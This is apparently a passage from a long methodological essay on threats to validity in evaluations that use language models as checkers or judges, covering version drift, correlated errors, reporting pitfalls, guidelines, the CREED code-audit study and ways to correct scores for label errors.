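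Someone who runs a detector once on each of two model snapshots can mistake random variation for an effect of the version. One of the five studies, by Zhou and colleagues, used GPT-3.5 to detect vulnerable code. Over 30 runs on a single snapshot, the precision of one configuration ranged from 50% to 82%, while its accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%.

Another rerun suggests that a method that helps with one version of a model can hurt with another version of the same model. In the original study, summaries of programs improved when the prompt included extra information about the program. In the rerun, which used a possibly newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the extra information still improved summaries of Java code slightly but made summaries of Python and PHP code worse.

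Other results were much more stable. For a tool that extracts the structure of computer logs, 25 of the 32 published figures fell within the range of the reruns, and the other seven were close to it.

### Newer checkers show the same problem

The GPT-4 models are old, but several studies from 2026 reran checkers on recent generations of models and also found large changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the papers in the main sample as acceptable, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% as acceptable. Human reviewers gave favourable ratings in 31% of their reviews of these papers. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the two Opus versions differed by 52 percentage points.

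The two versions still ranked papers fairly similarly. On a separate set of 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. The acceptance threshold changed much more than the ranking, so switching versions would affect a conference less if it used the scores only to rank papers than if it applied a fixed cut-off.

Guo also tried to remove the gap by telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the main sample, and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%. This is a reason to doubt that a better prompt would easily make the hate-speech detectors agree, although Guo did not adjust the prompt separately for each version.

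Part of the change came from what the models wrote before they gave a rating. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had each version rate both its own criticisms and the other's. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer version's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points on average. When Guo had the criticisms rewritten in neutral language, those from the newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one. Opus 5.5 therefore found more to object to and also judged papers more harshly. It is too early to say which version is closer to the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

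Newer models are not always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set, but not clearly different on ordinary proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each.

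Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each type of change. If all scores have moved up or down but the order is the same, users can recalibrate them. If the order has changed, they need to score everything again with the new model. If nearly all scores are identical, they should not use the new model for that task. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the models, on items of known quality, are enough to tell which response is needed. They set the check's exact cut-offs after seeing some of their data, though the check also gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

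A model that passes a check on one task may not work on another. Mistral Small 3.2 could still distinguish good from bad items when it reviewed code, and rewording the prompt partly restored the variation in its scores for proposals. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It also found that an update's effect could depend on the prompting method. Gemini Flash Lite generally improved from one version to the next, but Qwen's performance rose and fell.

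The study closest to the hate-speech experiment is *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which compared recent models from different companies. Gemma 4, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 mostly made the same moderation decisions but differed systematically in some cases. Gemini labelled many posts "rude" that Gemma had labelled as intolerance or threats, and it called a few of them safe. This resembles GPT-4.1's choice of "toxic" over "hateful". Most of these differences would matter on a website that removes only intolerance and threats, but not on one that also removes rude posts.

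### How much evidence another model adds

Testing a checker on more models is the obvious remedy, but models that learned from much of the same text share many of their mistakes, so the number of models can exaggerate the amount of new evidence. If *n* models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their votes contain about as much independent information as

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

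models whose errors are unrelated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. Across their six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and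 adding them to the panel of six raised its majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

The formula describes votes on individual items, but the same reasoning partly applies to repeated tests of a method. If three models trained on similar text all do well on an old collection of tweets, the tweets may have been in all their training data, or the models may share the labellers' assumptions about hate. In either case, the third success adds little evidence that the method works.

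A failure can be much more informative than a success, even on a closely related model. If the step-by-step questions do worse than a simpler prompt on just one model, that refutes the claim that they help on every model. Guo's results also show that two versions from the same family can rank papers similarly and still have very different thresholds. Rerunning a checker on the next version is therefore a good way to test whether its threshold is stable, but a poor way to find mistakes that the whole family makes.

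### When one model is enough

Cost is the most common reason for using only one model, and it is sometimes a good reason. Angermeir and colleagues paid about $30 for each repetition of part of Pan and colleagues' experiment, but the VulValidate audit of vulnerability labels cost about $60,000 with a single model. Repeating that audit with a second model at a similar price would have used money that could have paid people to check more of the labels.

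A single snapshot is also useful for comparing prompts. If a researcher runs two prompts on the same snapshot and the same tweets, a difference in their scores can't come from a change of model. If the difference holds over enough repetitions to rule out chance, it is strong evidence that one prompt works better on that snapshot. The code-summary experiment shows why the researcher should not assume that the same prompt will work better on the next version.

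A single model's result can also show that a task is possible. The June 2023 model caught 128 of the 156 hateful tweets, so a general language model can apply this definition to most of them without task-specific training, even though later models scored lower. A poor result is weaker evidence that language models can't do the task. The January 2024 model's recall of 41% does not show that they are bad at detecting hate, because another model had twice the recall with the same prompt.

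Angermeir and colleagues suggest adding an open-weight model to studies of commercial ones, since a provider cannot easily withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. Researchers still need to name the exact file they used, because many people use compressed copies, which store a model's weights less precisely and can behave differently. When Evertz and colleagues attacked one supplier's copies of CodeLlama, an open model for programming, the uncompressed copy revealed a secret key in 19% of attempts and a lightly compressed one in 63%.

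Naming the snapshot used for the hate-speech detector would have taken no effort, and rerunning 416 labelled tweets before a change of model would have taken very little. A moderation team that reran them before moving from the June 2023 model to the January 2024 one would have seen the number of missed hateful tweets rise from 28 to 92.

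## How published studies report these threats

Vishwamitra and colleagues called their model only "GPT-4", and such incomplete identification is common. Evertz and colleagues ran their version experiment as part of a survey of 72 papers, and found that 62 did not fully identify the models they used and that none of those 62 acknowledged the omission.

### A survey of 72 papers

Evertz and colleagues surveyed papers published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading conferences, four on security and four on software engineering. From more than 1,000 search results, they kept the papers that dealt with security or safety and depended on a language model for their main contribution. Fifteen of these papers are about detecting vulnerabilities, but many cover other subjects, such as attacks on language models, so the survey is only partly about checkers.

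Evertz and colleagues checked papers for nine problems they call pitfalls. Two reviewers from a team of 15 read each paper and rated every pitfall without seeing each other's ratings. They chose "present" if the pitfall affected the whole paper, "partly present" if it affected only part of it, and "likely present" if they had good reason to suspect it but no proof. For example, they rated contamination "likely present" if a benchmark was online before the model's training data ended. In all three cases, they also recorded whether the paper discussed the pitfall. The two reviewers then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled the 25 of 648 ratings still in dispute.

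| Pitfall | Meaning | Present or partly present | Likely present | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact model | 62 | 0 | 0 of 62 |
| Data leakage | The model may have trained on test data (contamination) | 20 | 27 | 10 of 47 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper extends its claims to untested models | 33 | 1 | 5 of 34 |
| Context truncation | Some inputs are too long for the model | 18 | 6 | 10 of 24 |
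| Prompt sensitivity | All models get the same prompt, or a vague one | 18 | 5 | 5 of 23 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 5 | 17 | 2 of 22 |
| Data poisoning | The training data includes unchecked web pages | 3 | 17 | 0 of 20 |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model made the labels and nobody checked them | 14 | 1 | 9 of 15 |
| Model collapse | The model trained on text from other models | 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

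The counts add up to 257 pitfalls, of which the papers discussed 41, or 16.0%. Evertz and colleagues report 15.7%, which matches 41 out of 261, so their text probably leaves out four cases. Some of their other percentages contradict the counts. They give 15.3% for the eight papers where label inaccuracy was fully present, but 8 of 72 is 11.1%. They also put data leakage at 65.2% in one place and 57% in another, and the counts support the higher figure.

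Every paper had at least one pitfall fully or partly present. The strict rule for model ambiguity makes this less alarming. A paper has that pitfall if it omits any detail needed to identify the model, even how much an open-weight model was compressed. Still, the ten papers without model ambiguity all had some other pitfall.

The reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.55. It was much higher for label inaccuracy (0.72) and model ambiguity (0.69) than for data leakage (0.28) and the surrogate fallacy (0.27), so the counts for the last two depend more on who did the rating.

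### Why authors discuss some threats and not others

Authors discussed label inaccuracy in 60% of the affected papers and model ambiguity in none. Evertz and colleagues take this as a sign that few researchers are aware of model ambiguity. That is probably part of the explanation, but model ambiguity is also easier to fix. An author who notices that the model's version is missing can add it in a few words, and the paper is then no longer affected. Checking thousands of labels made by a language model takes much more work, so an author who knows about the problem may acknowledge it and leave it unfixed. The comparison therefore exaggerates the difference in awareness.

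Authors also rarely discussed pitfalls that reviewers could not confirm. They discussed 40 of the 183 pitfalls rated present or partly present, but only 1 of the 74 rated likely. The rating process may partly explain this difference, since authors who discuss a possible leak may give reviewers enough evidence to rate it as present.

The survey's label pitfall covers only labels made by language models, so the survey provides little information about wrong labels in general. A paper that tested a detector on BigVul would not have this pitfall, although the VulValidate audit rejected 43% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels. None of the nine pitfalls covers faulty reference solutions, overly strict tests or disagreement between human annotators.

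Cao and colleagues surveyed 572 code benchmarks, in a study cited by Baltes and colleagues. The builders of 84.2% of the benchmarks had not considered how much of the code their tests covered, and the builders of 82.5% had not addressed contamination. Similarly, a survey by Evertz and colleagues found that 79% of the papers affected by data leakage did not discuss it.

### Naming, estimating and reducing a threat

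A paper counts as discussing a threat whether it mentions the threat in passing or measures it carefully. Authors can name a threat, estimate its size, or reduce it.

Context truncation shows the difference between naming a threat, estimating it and reducing it. Older models could read only a short input, so evaluators cut off the end of long functions, sometimes including the line with the flaw. An author names the threat by writing that some functions may have been too long. To estimate it, Evertz and colleagues counted tokens, the word fragments that models read, in three vulnerability datasets. About half of the 37,409 functions labelled vulnerable had more than 512 tokens. In eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection, at least one model had a limit of 512 tokens or fewer. An author could reduce the threat by using a model that accepts longer inputs. Counting the tokens takes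 a few minutes on an ordinary computer and gives readers a good reason to distrust a low score.

Three recent studies handle their threats quite differently.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can review assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system, such as an infusion pump, is safe. Four models reviewed four cases, and the researchers rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness.

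Yu and colleagues say in their section on threats that no ground truth exists for such reviews, so the ratings may be subjective. To reduce this threat, they involved two reviewers, which led to clearer rating guidelines, but they do not report there how closely the two agreed. The main results use only one reviewer's ratings. By those ratings, where lower is better, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews, averaging 1.95 to GPT-4.1's 2.19. A second person's ratings could easily reverse such a small difference.

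In the same section, Yu and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to models other than the four tested. They don't say how much models differ, although the paper contains relevant evidence. The models had also scored the assurance cases themselves, and the paper reports Fleiss' kappa for 12 combinations of review criterion and prompt. Kappa was negative for nine combinations and never exceeded 0.15, so the models agreed about as often as they would by chance. It overstates the differences between the models, because it treats scores of 3 and 4 as a complete disagreement and the models' average scores were fairly similar. Even so, citing these figures in the warning would have shown readers that another model would probably give many individual documents a different score.

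**Rules with nested exceptions.** In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared language models with a rule engine made by their own company, Aethis. The benchmark has 225 scenarios in which the task is, for example, to decide whether an applicant qualifies under a rule with exceptions, some of which have their own exceptions.

A program computed the expected answers for 56 scenarios about a UK immigration requirement, and Simpson and colleagues disclose that nobody checked each one by hand. These scenarios make up a quarter of the benchmark, so readers know that errors in the answers could affect at most that share, though not how many answers are wrong.

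The 56 answers are also weak evidence of the engine's accuracy, even though it matched every expected answer. The program worked from the company's own formal version of the rules. If that version misstates the law, the engine and the expected answers can share the mistake, while a language model that applies the law correctly will lose points. One of the authors wrote and validated the formal version, which gives some protection against such errors.

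Simpson and colleagues plan to avoid this problem in 55 new scenarios. They will write each expected answer from the text of the rules before looking at the stored answer, and have an expert examine any mismatch. By July 2026 they had written 16 of the scenarios. The new scenarios are about construction insurance, so they cannot reveal errors in the 56 immigration answers. The team had already checked 43 other immigration scenarios by hand, so checking these 56 seems feasible.

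The same paper discloses and corrects an error in its test program, which had cut off some of GPT-5.3's replies before the answer appeared and then scored them as wrong. After the fix, the model's score on 11 insurance scenarios rose from 3 to 7. Readers had particular reason to want this error disclosed because it had made a competitor to the researchers' own product look worse. The paper also withdraws a finding about GPT-5.4 because no saved script could reproduce it and a new run gave the opposite result.

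One study estimated the threat from changing models by rerunning its tests. Between March and April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the spacecraft scenarios rose from 61 to 67 out of 68 under the same model name. In March, the model had failed all ten attempts at each of seven scenarios, so chance is unlikely to explain the change.

**Code review over several rounds.** Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 tasks from real projects, in *From Static to Dynamic*. They used it to test whether models can find defects and follow them through several rounds of code review. They dealt with most of the threats to their labels while building the benchmark, and they describe this work in their account of its construction.

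A language model drafted the labels from the code changes and the human reviewers' comments. Zheng and colleagues kept a task only if three runs of the model produced consistent labels. Two developers then checked each remaining task independently, and a third joined if they disagreed. The researchers also removed code changes that later turned out to have introduced bugs. This lowers the risk that a model being evaluated loses points for reporting a real defect that the original reviewers missed.

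The two developers' Cohen's kappa was 0.87, above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.8 for firm conclusions. But both saw the same draft, so a plausible mistake in it could have misled both. To estimate how often that happened, other developers could label a random sample of tasks without seeing the draft.

Requiring three consistent runs also excludes tasks on which the language model gave inconsistent answers. Those tasks were probably harder than average, so models may do better on MCR-Bench than on ordinary code reviews.

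Zheng and colleagues also estimated a threat in their scoring, which relied on an LLM judge to decide whether a model's comment described one of the recorded defects. They had four senior developers assess a tenth of the comments and compared several automatic methods with the developers' judgments. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, reached a weighted kappa of 0.73 with the developers, a measure that gives partial credit for near agreement. Methods that only count shared words reached at most 0.27.

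This is good evidence for using the judge, but the judge still makes enough mistakes to affect close comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished first with an F1 of 0.551, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with 0.542. The judge is closely related to GPT-5.2 and may favour it, so the two models' order is uncertain. Rescoring the comments with the Anthropic and Google judges that Zheng and colleagues also tested would show whether the order holds.

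### Rewriting a vague warning

Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, tested whether language models can tell if a set of requirements for a piece of text contradict one another. One requirement might say that an email address contains exactly one "@", for example, and another that it does not end with a full stop. Their section on threats includes this sentence:

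> The collected requirements in the dataset may be impacted by selection bias.

The sentence could appear unchanged in almost any paper. It doesn't say how the researchers selected the requirements, which way the selection might push the results, or which conclusions are at risk. The rest of the paper contains enough information for a better version:

> Our 340 sets of requirements combine requirements and their opposites for only 12 kinds of text, all taken from common programming exercises used in job interviews. Sets about the same kind of text are closely related, so our results are less certain than they would be with 340 independent sets. The results also may not hold for industrial requirements, which are often longer and less precise.

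The new version is longer, but it makes clear that the study is fairly relevant to someone checking short password rules and not to someone with a 200-page specification. Chen and colleagues could also estimate how well the results generalize, without new experiments, by reporting them for each of the 12 kinds of text. If a model did well on ten kinds and badly on two, its overall average would be a poor guide to how it would do on a thirteenth.

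The paper acknowledges possible contamination, since models may have seen the original exercises in training, but argues that unusual combinations with negated requirements are less likely to have appeared there. This argument is reasonable, and comparing the models' results on the original requirements with those on the unusual combinations would help test it. Negated requirements may also be harder, so the comparison would be imperfect, but a small difference would be reassuring.

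The researchers are more specific about the reference answers. They wrote the reference checkers and the test examples themselves, then made sure that the two were consistent. This check catches slips, but it is less likely to catch a requirement that they misread both times, so a second team would have to write some of the test examples independently.

### What the guidelines ask for

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues are meant to make this kind of reporting more consistent. Twenty-two researchers developed them, and the latest revision dates from June 2026. There are eight guidelines, covering seven types of study, including those that use a language model as a judge and those that compare models on a benchmark. The word "must" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation. For benchmarks and metrics, the main points are:

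| Subject | Researchers must | Researchers should |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark and metric | Justify each choice in the paper and discuss its reliability and validity | Define what the benchmark measures, explain how its items were selected and describe its limits |
| Contamination | Give the sources and collection dates of any new benchmark | Discuss it as a limitation; keep some items of a new benchmark private |
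| Random variation | | Repeat the experiment, report the spread of results and justify the number of runs |
| Errors and disagreement | | Sort the failures by type; report all the ratings of an item when raters differ |
| Simpler methods | | Compare the model with a method that does not use a language model, where possible |

Researchers following the guidelines cannot justify a metric only by citing earlier papers that used it. They should also consider who assigned the labels and what those people meant by them. The label "bug", for instance, depends on what the labeller counts as a bug. The same problem arose in the vulnerability audits.

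Another guideline recommends including an open-weight model as a baseline. Others include checking language models' outputs against human judgment and reporting limitations and the steps taken to reduce them. If a commercial tool hides part of what an AI agent did, researchers must report this as a limitation.

The requirements in the table are mostly about naming threats, and most of the steps that would estimate their size are only recommended. A researcher could meet every requirement without rereading a single reference label. The guidelines advise looking at individual test cases when a score is surprising, and they mention faulty tests as a possible cause. But wrong labels can also produce an unsurprising score, as they did for years on BigVul.

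Studies that compare models must use established benchmarks or give rigorous reasons for creating new ones. This requirement makes results easier to compare, but it also favours older benchmarks, which have known faults and a higher risk of contamination, so it could make matters worse. Researchers can correct a benchmark before using it, and the guidelines recommend reporting results on both the original and corrected versions where feasible.

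### Cost, page limits and empty compliance

The most obvious objection is that repeated runs, human checks and extra models take money or time that a small research group may not have. Baltes and colleagues answer that the distinction between "must" and "should" takes such limits into account. They also want researchers to justify the number of runs, for example with a small pilot study, which can show that a few are enough. This is a fair answer, but it lets a group with little money leave out the measurements that would show how serious a threat is.

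However, some of the most useful steps take almost no time. Chen and colleagues, for example, already have the results they would need for each kind of text. Checking a random sample of 100 labels takes longer, but much less time than checking the whole benchmark.

Page limits are a weaker objection, because authors can report many items either in the paper or in supplementary material, such as an online appendix. They have to justify their benchmarks and metrics in the paper itself, but can do so briefly. Baltes and colleagues compare their approach with guidelines by Navarro and colleagues for research on human–computer interaction, which are less demanding. Under those guidelines, a modest technical evaluation is enough, and authors can disclose only the prompts that matter most to their claims. Baltes and colleagues chose broader coverage, which gives readers more to check but also requires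 more writing from authors.

A required discussion of threats may become a formality, and this is the hardest objection to answer. An author can write that results "may not generalise", satisfy the checklist and change nothing. The ban on justifying a metric only by its earlier use removes one common shortcut, and the guidelines advise peer reviewers on judging what authors have written. Reviewers still have to read the answers critically, because if they check only that a threats section exists, the sentence about selection bias will pass as easily as its longer replacement.

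A survey by Korn and colleagues of 105 people who select papers for software engineering conferences suggests that reviewers care about what the guidelines require. The items that respondents considered essential matched the guidelines on model versions, prompts and limitations. But these opinions don't show that good reporting makes results more reliable. The survey by Evertz and colleagues can't show this either, because it counts a paper as having a pitfall even if the paper discusses it.

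Baltes and colleagues developed their guidelines through discussion and expert review, the same way medical researchers developed CONSORT, the standard for reporting clinical trials. A conference could test the checklist's effect more directly by asking a random half of its authors to complete it before submitting. Other researchers could then audit the labels and rerun the experiments in a sample of papers from each half.

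## Auditing code with CREED: an evaluation designed to reduce the threats

CREED looks for vulnerabilities in a single function by inferring what the function's developer assumed. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) evaluates it with safeguards against many of the usual threats to validity. The earlier audit by Risse and colleagues, including Böhme, found that it's often impossible to tell whether a function is vulnerable without seeing its context. CREED therefore explains possible flaws and the conditions that would trigger them, instead of answering yes or no.

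CREED is one long prompt that tells the model to list what a function does, infer the developer's assumptions, and assess whether each is reasonable and when it would fail. One test login function returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, presumably so that attackers can't tell the two apart. But it spends time scrambling the password only if the user exists, so a slower reply reveals that the username is real. CREED was the only one of five methods to find this flaw.

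The test used 50 functions, each with a known vulnerability. A finding counted as a match if its explanation agreed with the vulnerability's public description and fix. CREED produced at least one match for 39 of the 50 functions, a recall of 78%.

### Choosing the functions

Liu and Böhme started with 2,751 vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. They filtered the functions with nearly the same rule as PrimeVul to avoid the worst errors in labels taken from patches. This left 903 functions from 622 vulnerabilities. They drew functions at random and read each one, stopping when they had 50 that contained the root cause of the vulnerability.

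Liu and Böhme had to read 60 functions, and discarded 10 (17%) that only called the faulty function or had changed in the same commit. PrimeVul had the most reliable labels in the earlier audits, so even a careful automatic rule can mislabel functions. Without the manual check, a method could have lost points for not finding a flaw that was somewhere else. Liu and Böhme do not say how many people made this check or how often those people disagreed.

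Random sampling kept them from choosing cases that suited CREED, and the mix of flaws in the sample is close to that of the 622. However, the 622 are only 23% of the vulnerabilities they started with. The result provides little evidence about flaws whose fixes are spread over several functions.

Liu and Böhme wanted to prevent contamination, and say they used only vulnerabilities disclosed after the training cutoff of the backbone model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether they did depends on which cutoff they mean. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives August 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff" and January 2026 as the "training data cutoff". Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only August 2025, and the model's system card describes public web data up to May 2025.

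If some training data dates from January 2026, it could overlap with five of the seven months in the sample. Liu and Böhme could check for an effect by reporting recall separately for vulnerabilities disclosed from February 2026 onwards. The comparison between methods is less at risk than the 78% figure, because all five methods ran on the same model and any leaked answers could have helped all of them.

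### The second model and the judge

To test whether the result depended on Claude, Liu and Böhme repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They report that CREED again had the highest recall, but give no figures. This is some evidence that the ranking holds on another model. It doesn't show whether recall was still near 78% or whether CREED's lead had shrunk to one function.

The main experiment will also become harder to repeat. The model's identifier has no date, and Anthropic now lists Sonnet 4.6 as a legacy model that it may retire as early as February 2027. Liu and Böhme set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, which reduces random variation, but they report only one result per method.

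An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, decided which findings matched the known vulnerability. Liu and Böhme chose a judge from a different model family because models may favour text from their own family. They then had two PhD students in security label 50 random findings without seeing the judge's decisions. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the judge agreed with them on 48 (96%), wrongly rejecting two real matches.

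The 96% agreement overstates how well the judge recognizes matches, because most findings do not match. The five methods produced 912 findings, and at least 122 of them (13%) were matches. A random sample of 50 would contain about seven matches that the judge accepted, plus the two it missed. A judge that rejected everything would therefore have agreed with the students about 82% of the time. GPT-5.4 may have missed around a fifth of the real matches, though two errors are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

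To limit the effect of the judge's errors, Liu and Böhme checked every match it accepted, across all methods, and found only one mistake. The remaining errors can therefore only make recall too low. They also examined CREED's 11 misses and found that the judge had wrongly rejected a match in two of them. Correcting these would raise CREED's recall to 82%, but they kept the lower figure. Raising it would be unfair to the other methods unless their misses were checked just as carefully.

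### The price of a small sample

Reading each function by hand improves the labels but keeps the sample small. For a share *p* measured on *n* random items, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a recall of 50%, the margin is 14 percentage points for 50 functions, 7 for 200 and 3 for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many functions. To get 200 confirmed functions, Liu and Böhme would have had to read about 240, which would take around 120 hours at the pace of Risse and colleagues.

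This formula is unreliable for small samples, especially when the share is near 0 or 1. *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars for language-model tests, recommends other intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, is 65% to 87% for CREED's recall.

The comparison with the closest competitor, which found 34 of the vulnerabilities, is also uncertain. Suppose CREED found all of those 34 and five more. If the two methods were equally good, each of the five vulnerabilities found by only one method would be equally likely to be found by either, and the same method would find all five one time in 16. If each method found some flaws that the other missed, a gap of five would be even more likely to arise by chance. The sample therefore gives only modest evidence that CREED is better than this competitor, but stronger evidence that it is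 better than the methods that found 27 or fewer.

### Overhead instead of false alarms

Every function in the test was vulnerable, so recall alone would reward a method for listing every flaw it could think of. Liu and Böhme couldn't simply count the unmatched findings as false alarms either, because some describe real flaws that nobody was looking for. They instead report overhead, the number of findings a person would have to read for each known vulnerability found:

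overhead = all findings / vulnerabilities found

For CREED, this is 310 / 39 = 7.9. The table also shows how many vulnerabilities a reader would find by reading only the first one or three findings for each function.

| Method | Found (of 50) | Findings | Overhead | Found in first finding | Found in first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREED | 39 | 310 | 7.9 | 23 | 36 |
| Claude's thinking mode | 34 | 384 | 11.3 | 27 | 30 |
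| Step-by-step prompt | 27 | 141 | 5.2 | 24 | 27 |
| VulTrial (four agents that debate) | 21 | 69 | 3.3 | 19 | 20 |
| RepoAudit | 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 1 | – |

(RepoAudit handles only certain memory errors, and just two of the 50 vulnerabilities were of a type it supports.)

CREED is the best choice for someone who will read two or three findings per function, but two other methods do better for someone who reads only one. Reducing overhead can also greatly reduce recall. When Liu and Böhme had VulTrial's agents filter CREED's findings, overhead fell to 2.8 but recall fell to 36%.

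To estimate how many unmatched findings were real, Liu and Böhme read the first finding for each function. Of these 50 findings, 23 matched the known vulnerability, 14 described other real flaws and 13 were false alarms. In ten of the false alarms, another part of the program already prevented the problem. This gives a precision of 74% for first findings, but they were judging their own tool and did not repeat the check for the other methods.

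The evaluation also tested every method on the repaired versions of the functions. After the repair, CREED stopped reporting the known flaw in 33 of its 39 successes but still reported it in the other six. This is good evidence that most matches depended on the actual defect. However, the test counts only reports of that defect, not anything else CREED may report about a repaired function.

Overhead would probably be much higher on a whole program. CREED produced about six findings per function. If it produced as many for safe functions, and one function in 100 had a vulnerability of the kind tested, a person would have to read about 800 findings for each of those vulnerabilities it found. Some of the other findings would be real flaws, but a sample of vulnerable functions can't show how many. Running CREED on a random sample of ordinary functions and checking the findings would give a better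 estimate.

### Auditing someone else's labels

Most teams cannot build a new benchmark but can check part of an existing one. The simplest way is to draw 200 items at random and have people decide the right answer without seeing the label or the checker's verdict. A random sample can reveal errors that the checker shares with the labels, which an audit guided by model disagreement can miss.

If 20 of the 200 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 15%. Five errors in an audit of 50 items would give the same estimate but a wider interval, 4% to 21%. At the pace of the earlier audits, reading 200 vulnerable functions would take around 100 hours, about eight times as long as checking 200 factual statements.

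A team that cares about recall should sample separately from the items labelled faulty and those labelled sound, because label errors matter more when faults are rare. In an example from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), one post in 1,000 breaks the rules and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so about half of the flagged posts are harmless.

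### Correcting the score

The audit result can be used to correct a checker's score. If *m* is the measured agreement with the labels and *e* is the share of wrong labels, the first section's formula for independent errors can be solved for the true accuracy *a*:

*a* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

With *m* = 0.86 and *e* = 0.10, this gives 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. The team should repeat the calculation at both ends of the interval for *e*:

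| Assumed share of wrong labels | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 15% | 1.01 |

An accuracy of 1.01 is impossible. It appears because 0.86 exceeds 0.85, the maximum possible if errors are independent and 15% of labels are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) caps such values at 1. The audit therefore supports a range of about 0.92 to 1, before accounting for random variation in *m*.

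Lee and colleagues use a more general version of the formula, with separate rates for the two kinds of error. Rogan and Gladen published this version in 1978 for medical screening.

This fails when something makes the same items hard for both, such as an ambiguous requirement. The score of 0.86 then fits many true accuracies, even if exactly 10% of the labels are wrong:

| Share of the wrong labels that the checker repeats | True accuracy |
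|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.76 |

The formula returns 0.95 in every row. In the last row, the uncorrected score was already ten points too high, and the correction increases the error. The team can't detect this from *m* and *e*, but it can from the audit. If the checker were 95% accurate and its errors were independent, it would repeat about one of the 20 wrong labels. If it repeats six, the team should not use the formula.

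The correction is also risky for comparing checkers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, using LLM judges to score their answers. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. A correction that assumed the judges had the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

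### Rescoring and prediction-powered inference

A team that has audited 200 items can avoid the independence assumption by rescoring the checker on those items alone. Suppose the audit found 20 of the original labels wrong, and the checker had matched 168 of the 200 labels (0.84), including six of the wrong ones. Correcting the labels turns those six apparent successes into errors and the checker's 14 disagreements with wrong labels into successes. The checker was therefore right on 176 items (0.88), with a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

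Rescoring can be more precise than the formula even when errors are independent. At a true accuracy of 0.95, rescoring 200 items has a margin of about 3 points, while the formula has a margin of nearly 5 from uncertainty about *e* alone. Lee and colleagues have a more general method that estimates the two error rates separately, and they derive a condition for when it is more precise than human scoring alone. With both error rates at 10% and a large audit, the condition holds only if the true accuracy is between about 0.17 and 0.83. The simple formula is most useful to a reader who has only a published score and error rate.

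Rescoring ignores what the team knows about the rest of the benchmark. Prediction-powered inference uses both by combining a small number of human labels with many cheaper labels from a model or another imperfect source. In its usual form, a language model supplies the cheap labels, but here the benchmark's original labels can play that role. The estimate is

*h* + λ(*m* − *m*ₛ)

where *h* is the rescored accuracy on the audited items, *m*ₛ is the agreement with the original labels on those same items, and *m* is the agreement on the rest. The weight λ determines how much the cheap labels count. In the example, the checker scored 0.84 on the audited items but 0.86 on the rest, so the audited sample was probably a little harder than average. The second term adjusts for that.

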